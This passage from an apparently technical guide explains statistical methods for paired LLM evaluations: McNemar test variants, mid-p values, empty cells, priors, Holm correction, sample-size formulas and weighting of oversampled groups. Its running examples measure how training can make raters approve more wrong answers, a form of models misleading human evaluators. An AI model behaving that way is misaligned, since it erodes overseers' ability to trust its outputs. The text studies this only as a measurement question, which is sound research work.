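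The exact test doesn't use the curve, but it can't reach the 5% level with fewer than six discordant pairs. If all the pairs go in one direction, the two-sided p-value is 2 × (½)⁵ = 0.063 for five pairs and 0.031 for six. With six to eight pairs, all must go in the same direction for the result to be significant, while with nine, one can go the other way. In Example A, only three items moved between right-rejected and wrong-approved in either direction, so no split could have been significant.

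*A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (2026) compared people with audio language models at noticing faults in damaged recordings, with at most eight clips in each of its 48 cells. Exact tests gave p-values below 0.05 in only two cells, both with a split of 8–0. In three others, all five discordant clips favoured the same judge, but five were too few for the p-value to fall below 0.05.

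Two other versions of the test are common. The *continuity correction* subtracts one from the difference before squaring it:

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(|b-c|-1)^2}{b+c}$$

The *mid-p* version starts from the exact p-value and subtracts the probability of the observed split:

$$p_{\text{mid}} = p_{\text{exact}} - \binom{b+c}{b}\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{b+c}$$

The exact test counts the observed split in full among the results "at least as uneven", in each direction. Mid-p counts half of it. (If $b = c$, the mid-p value is 1 minus half the probability of that split.)

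| Split | Chi-squared | Continuity-corrected | Exact | Mid-p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4–0 | 0.046 | 0.134 | 0.125 | 0.063 |
| 5–0 | 0.025 | 0.074 | 0.063 | 0.031 |
| 6–0 | 0.014 | 0.041 | 0.031 | 0.016 |
| 7–1 | 0.034 | 0.077 | 0.070 | 0.039 |
| 16–6 | 0.033 | 0.055 | 0.053 | 0.035 |

The last two rows are medical examples from Fagerland and colleagues. In the first, doctors tested 21 children for oversensitive airways before and after a stem cell transplant. The second comes from 161 cancer patients and shows that even a fairly large study can have few discordant pairs.

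Fagerland and colleagues also calculated how often each version raises a false alarm in 9,595 scenarios where nothing had changed, with 10 to 100 pairs of observations. A test at the 5% level should do so about 5% of the time.

| | Average false alarms | Highest | Average with 10 to 30 pairs | Pairs needed to detect a 25-point difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chi-squared | 4.3% | 5.4% | 3.5% | 42 |
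| Continuity-corrected | 1.9% | 3.6% | 0.9% | 50 |
| Exact | 2.0% | 3.7% | 0.9% | 49 |
| Mid-p | 3.5% | 4.95% | 2.1% | 43 |

The final column gives the number of pairs needed for an 80% chance of detecting a difference. It averages over several sets of conditions, so it isn't useful for planning a study. The exact test and the continuity correction need about six or seven more pairs than mid-p to detect the same difference. The false-positive rate of the plain chi-squared version slightly exceeded 5% in 29% of scenarios. The mid-p rate never exceeded 5%, although no theorem guarantees that.

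The paper advises against ever using the exact test or the continuity correction, but many researchers still use them. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) applies the continuity correction to 25 or more discordant pairs and the exact test to fewer. Düvel and Kopiez (2022), in *The paired A–Not A design within signal detection theory*, recommend the exact test over the approximate ones, now that computers make it easy. Their advice makes sense for someone who wants a guaranteed limit on the false-alarm rate. Mid-p is the better default for a transition table, where the main danger is usually missing a change in a small cell.

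The choice of test matters less as counts grow, but it can still decide a borderline case. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, found a gap of 0.46 points between two models on 10,042 questions, with a p-value of 0.049 from chi-squared and 0.054 from the exact test. The least favourable table for the programming result in Wen and colleagues' study, with 48 newly approved errors and 30 newly rejected ones, gives 0.054 from the exact test and 0.043 from mid-p. In each case the two p-values fall on either side of 0.05, but they are so close that the difference shouldn't change a reader's conclusion.

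### What an empty cell allows

Suppose the earlier model answered 100 items correctly and the later model broke none of them. The true breakage rate could still be above zero. If it were $r$, the chance of seeing no breakages would be $(1-r)^{100}$, which falls to 5% when $r$ is about 3%, so an empty cell is reasonably compatible with a rate of up to 3%. This upper limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of items that could have landed in the cell. For the 20 right-rejected answers in Example A, it would be 15%.

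The standard error formula from the previous section fails when there are no changes in either direction. It gives a standard error of zero, which implies that the two models are certain to be equally good. With 100 items, a *score interval*, which works out the uncertainty separately for each possible true difference, runs from about −3.7 to 3.7 points.

The 3% limit doesn't apply if the researchers kept only questions that the earlier model got wrong, because such a table can't contain any breakages.

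### Adding imaginary items

Zero is a poor estimate of the probability of a transition that could plausibly happen. A Bayesian analysis avoids it by starting from a *prior*, a set of expectations that is then updated using the data. The simplest prior for a transition table adds one imaginary item to every cell, which raises Example A's total from 200 items to 216.

| Example A | Cells | Items | Raw share | Share with prior |
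|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newly approved errors | 1 | 29 | 14.5% | 13.9% |
| Wrong-approved → right-rejected | 1 | 1 | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Breakages | 4 | 9 | 4.5% | 6.0% |
| All changes of state | 12 | 67 | 33.5% | 36.6% |

Adding one imaginary item to each cell barely changes the large cell but nearly doubles the smallest. Breakages rise by a third because they occupy four cells and so gain four imaginary items. Of the 16 imaginary items, 12 are in cells where the answer changes state, so using this prior is equivalent to assuming that three-quarters of answers will change, even though it treats every cell equally.

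That expectation distorts the estimates substantially when data are scarce. With 50 items instead of 200, the imaginary items would make up 24% of the total. If the later model broke none of 100 right answers, the estimated breakage rate with the prior would be 4/108, or 3.7%, which is higher than the 3% upper limit calculated above.

A more sensible prior would be the rerun table scaled down to a total of 16 items. In the invented rerun, about 11 of those would be on the diagonal and one would be a breakage, so the estimate for Example A's breakages would be 4.6%. This prior pulls the results towards no effect of training, which is at least the cautious direction. Anyone who uses a prior should also report the raw counts, so that readers can remove it.

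### Merging cells into groups

Small cells can also be merged. The groups described earlier (repairs, breakages, newly approved errors and so on) reduce Example A's sixteen cells to seven and raise the smallest count from one item to five. Each group also corresponds to a question that a developer might ask before seeing any data.

It matters whether a researcher groups the cells before or after seeing the table. Suppose training had no effect, and each of the six pairs of mirrored cells held four items in total. If the researcher grouped the cells before seeing the table, with one cell from each pair on each side, the split would be 12 items against 12 on average. If the researcher looked first and put the larger cell of each pair on the same side, the average split would be about 16.5 against 7.5, entirely because of how the groups were chosen.

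Researchers can prove that they chose the rule for judging a result before they saw the result. Before making the first model call in one experiment, Yang and Wang fixed their rule and recorded hashes of their files, which would reveal later edits. They then reported that the result had not met the rule.

Merging also hides details, such as how many of Example A's nine breakages the raters approved. A badly chosen group can hide even more. For example, someone interested in errors that raters accept might combine every item that moved into the wrong-approved column. That group has 34 items in both examples, but 29 of Example A's were newly approved errors and 25 of Example B's were breakages, a difference the researchers built the table to record.

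### Testing several groups

Testing several groups calls for Holm's method, introduced in the previous section. Here it is on four invented comparisons, with mid-p values:

| Split | Unadjusted p | Multiply by | Holm | Multiplying all by 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15–3 | 0.004 | 4 | 0.018 | 0.018 |
| 13–3 | 0.013 | 3 | 0.038 | 0.051 |
| 7–1 | 0.039 | 2 | 0.078 | 0.16 |
| 8–5 | 0.42 | 1 | 0.42 | 1 |

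An adjusted p-value can't be smaller than the one above it, and testing stops at the first one over 0.05. The third comparison was significant before the adjustment but no longer is. The second remains significant, though it would not be under the *Bonferroni correction*, which multiplies every p-value by the number of tests.

Small cells rarely reach significance after correction for multiple tests. With six tests, the smallest p-value must be below 0.0083, which in an exact test takes at least eight discordant pairs, even if all go in the same direction. In the audio study, an 8–0 split gives a p-value of 0.0078, which becomes 0.375 when multiplied by 48 to correct for multiple tests. The study sensibly presents its individual significant cells as hypotheses to confirm.

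Planning fewer tests is often better. *FutureBench* (2026), which examines whether models adopt false answers from a passage they are given, names one McNemar test as primary and labels the rest exploratory, without correcting them for multiple comparisons. For a study of preference training, the natural primary test compares newly approved with newly rejected errors. Researchers can use results from the other groups to choose what to test in later studies.

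### How many questions to ask

The number of items a study needs depends on how many verdicts will change and how uneven the changes will be. Let $d$ be the share of pairs that are discordant and $\delta$ the difference between the two directions. For a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% *power*, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size, the required number is

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{d} + 0.842\sqrt{d-\delta^2}}{\delta}\right)^2$$

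The formula comes from Connor (1987), and Stata's *power pairedproportions* uses a version of it. Suppose 20% of both-wrong items become newly approved and 10% become newly rejected. Then $d$ is 0.3, $\delta$ is 0.1, and

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96 \times 0.548 + 0.842 \times 0.539}{0.1}\right)^2 \approx 233.2$$

which rounds up to 234. Kotawala uses a slightly simpler formula that gives 228.

| Share discordant | 5-point difference | 10-point difference | 20-point difference |
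|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 626 | 155 | 37 |
| 30% | 940 | 234 | 57 |
| 40% | 1,254 | 312 | 77 |

Halving the difference to be detected roughly quadruples the number of items needed. More discordant pairs also increase that number, because changes that cancel out add noise. In the invented rerun table, raters changed their verdict on 28% of the both-wrong items with no training, so 30% is not a pessimistic assumption. Collecting several ratings per answer would reduce the noise, so fewer items would be needed.

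All 234 items must be ones that both models get wrong. If both models miss the same 45% of questions, roughly as in Example A, the researchers need about 520 questions to get 234 such items on average. About half the time, 520 questions would yield too few. Starting with 550 would make a shortfall unlikely.

Some common complications push the number up:

- Holm's method with six planned tests could require about 360 both-wrong items instead of 234, if the comparison of interest has to pass the strictest step.
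- Related questions carry less information than unrelated ones. With groups of $m$ questions whose changes have a correlation of $\rho$ within each group, the number grows by a factor of $1 + (m-1)\rho$. Five questions per article and a correlation of 0.1 would raise 234 to 328.
- Many calculators assume that each model answers different questions. Kotawala shows that multiplying the output of three common tools by one minus the correlation between the models, which looks like the right adjustment for pairing, gives only half the correct number. In his example the answer was 515 instead of 1,028.

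Dependence between questions can greatly increase the sample size needed. Kotawala calculated that 432 questions would be enough to distinguish two neighbouring models on the MMLU-Pro leaderboard if the questions were independent. But the gap between the models was concentrated in certain subjects, and allowing for that raised the number to 13,621, more than the benchmark contains.

For a finished study, the same calculation can be run in reverse to find the smallest difference the study could reliably detect. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) uses the approximation $2.8\sqrt{d/n}$, where $d$ is the proportion of discordant items and $n$ is the number of items. With 35 of its 200 items discordant, it could reliably detect only a difference of 8.3 points or more. In Example B, 14 of the 69 both-wrong items changed verdict, so the smallest reliably detectable rise was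 15 points, well above the observed 6.

Wen and colleagues had about 100 both-wrong items per comparison. If the two verdicts on each item were unrelated, about half would have changed, and the smallest reliably detectable rise would have been about 20 points. The two reading results (24.1 and 23.5 points) are above that, and the programming result (18.3 points) is slightly below it. A study of this size could easily have missed a rise of ten points, which would still matter to a developer.

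### Rating more of the rare transitions

Marking answers by program is much cheaper than paying raters, so it makes sense to mark every answer by program first. Researchers then know which items are repairs, breakages, right both times or wrong both times, and can choose how many of each to send to raters. They can *oversample* a rare group by sending more of its items than a random sample would contain.

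Suppose the models differ in correctness on 30% of all questions, and the researchers send 50 of those to raters. In five of the 50, the item is a breakage and raters approved both answers. The estimated share of all questions with such an approved breakage is

$$0.30 \times \frac{5}{50} = 3\%$$

For 5 items out of 50, the exact 95% interval is 3.3% to 21.8%. Multiplying both ends by 0.30 gives about 1.0% to 6.5% of all questions. Dividing the five items by the whole study's sample of, say, 250 would give 2%, which is wrong because the sample doesn't have the same mix of questions as the full set.

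The researchers could get a more precise estimate from a sample of 50 items by including only breakages, since repairs can't be approved breakages. If breakages make up half of the group, or 15% of all questions, a sample of 50 breakages should contain about ten approved ones. The estimate would still be 3%, but the interval would narrow to between 1.5% and 5.1%.

Any figure for the whole set of questions needs *weights*. An item's weight is its group's share of all questions divided by the group's share of the sample. Here is an invented study with the same sample sizes as Wen and colleagues':

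| | Share of all questions | Items rated | Weight | Net gain in approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right both times | 25% | 100 | 0.625 | 2 |
| Wrong both times | 45% | 100 | 1.125 | 24 |
| Differ in correctness | 30% | 50 | 1.5 | 3 |

By the raw counts, approval rose by 29/250, or 11.6 points. The weighted rise is 0.25 × 2% + 0.45 × 24% + 0.30 × 6% = 13.1 points. Weighted counts shouldn't go into McNemar's test, which would treat an item with a weight of 1.5 as one and a half independent observations. The researchers can test each group separately without weights, or use a bootstrap that resamples items within each group and applies the weights afterwards.

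Wen and colleagues may not have oversampled the items on which the models differed. They included 50, but if the models differed on 30% of questions, a random sample of 250 would have included about 75. Their description of the sampling gives neither the share of questions on which the models differed nor the weights, so readers can't tell whether these items were oversampled. With a share of 30%, one changed verdict among the 50 would move the approval rate by 0.6 points, more than a changed verdict in either of the other groups would.

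The estimated change in accuracy depends even more on the 50, because the other 200 items were right both times or wrong both times and so can't contribute to it. With a share of 30% and a roughly even split between repairs and breakages, the interval for the change would extend about eight points either way. The sample by itself would be weak evidence that accuracy barely moved. Marking every question gives better evidence and needs no raters. For the general reward, the accuracies that the study's critics reported agree with the published result.

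The problem doesn't affect the both-wrong rates, which use none of the 50 items. Only those 50 items could contain approved breakages. The paper published no estimate for these, and one based on so small a sample would have been rough.

### What a paper should print

A paper should print all sixteen raw counts, including the zeros. They fit in a small table and let readers regroup the cells, use a different test or remove a prior. Percentages are a poor substitute. For example, readers can't work out the number of both-wrong items from the rates Wen and colleagues published. *FutureBench* prints the discordant counts behind its prompt comparisons. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) goes further by releasing every model's score on every sentence pair, so anyone can recompute its results without running a model.

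If the researchers sampled some groups more heavily than others, they should also report the size of each group in the full question set and the weight given to its items. The sixteen counts should stay unweighted, because a weighted count of 3 could represent two items or twenty.

The paper also needs to report how many raters there were, how many judged each answer, and how many answers each rater judged, because three raters and 35 raters can produce the same sixteen counts.
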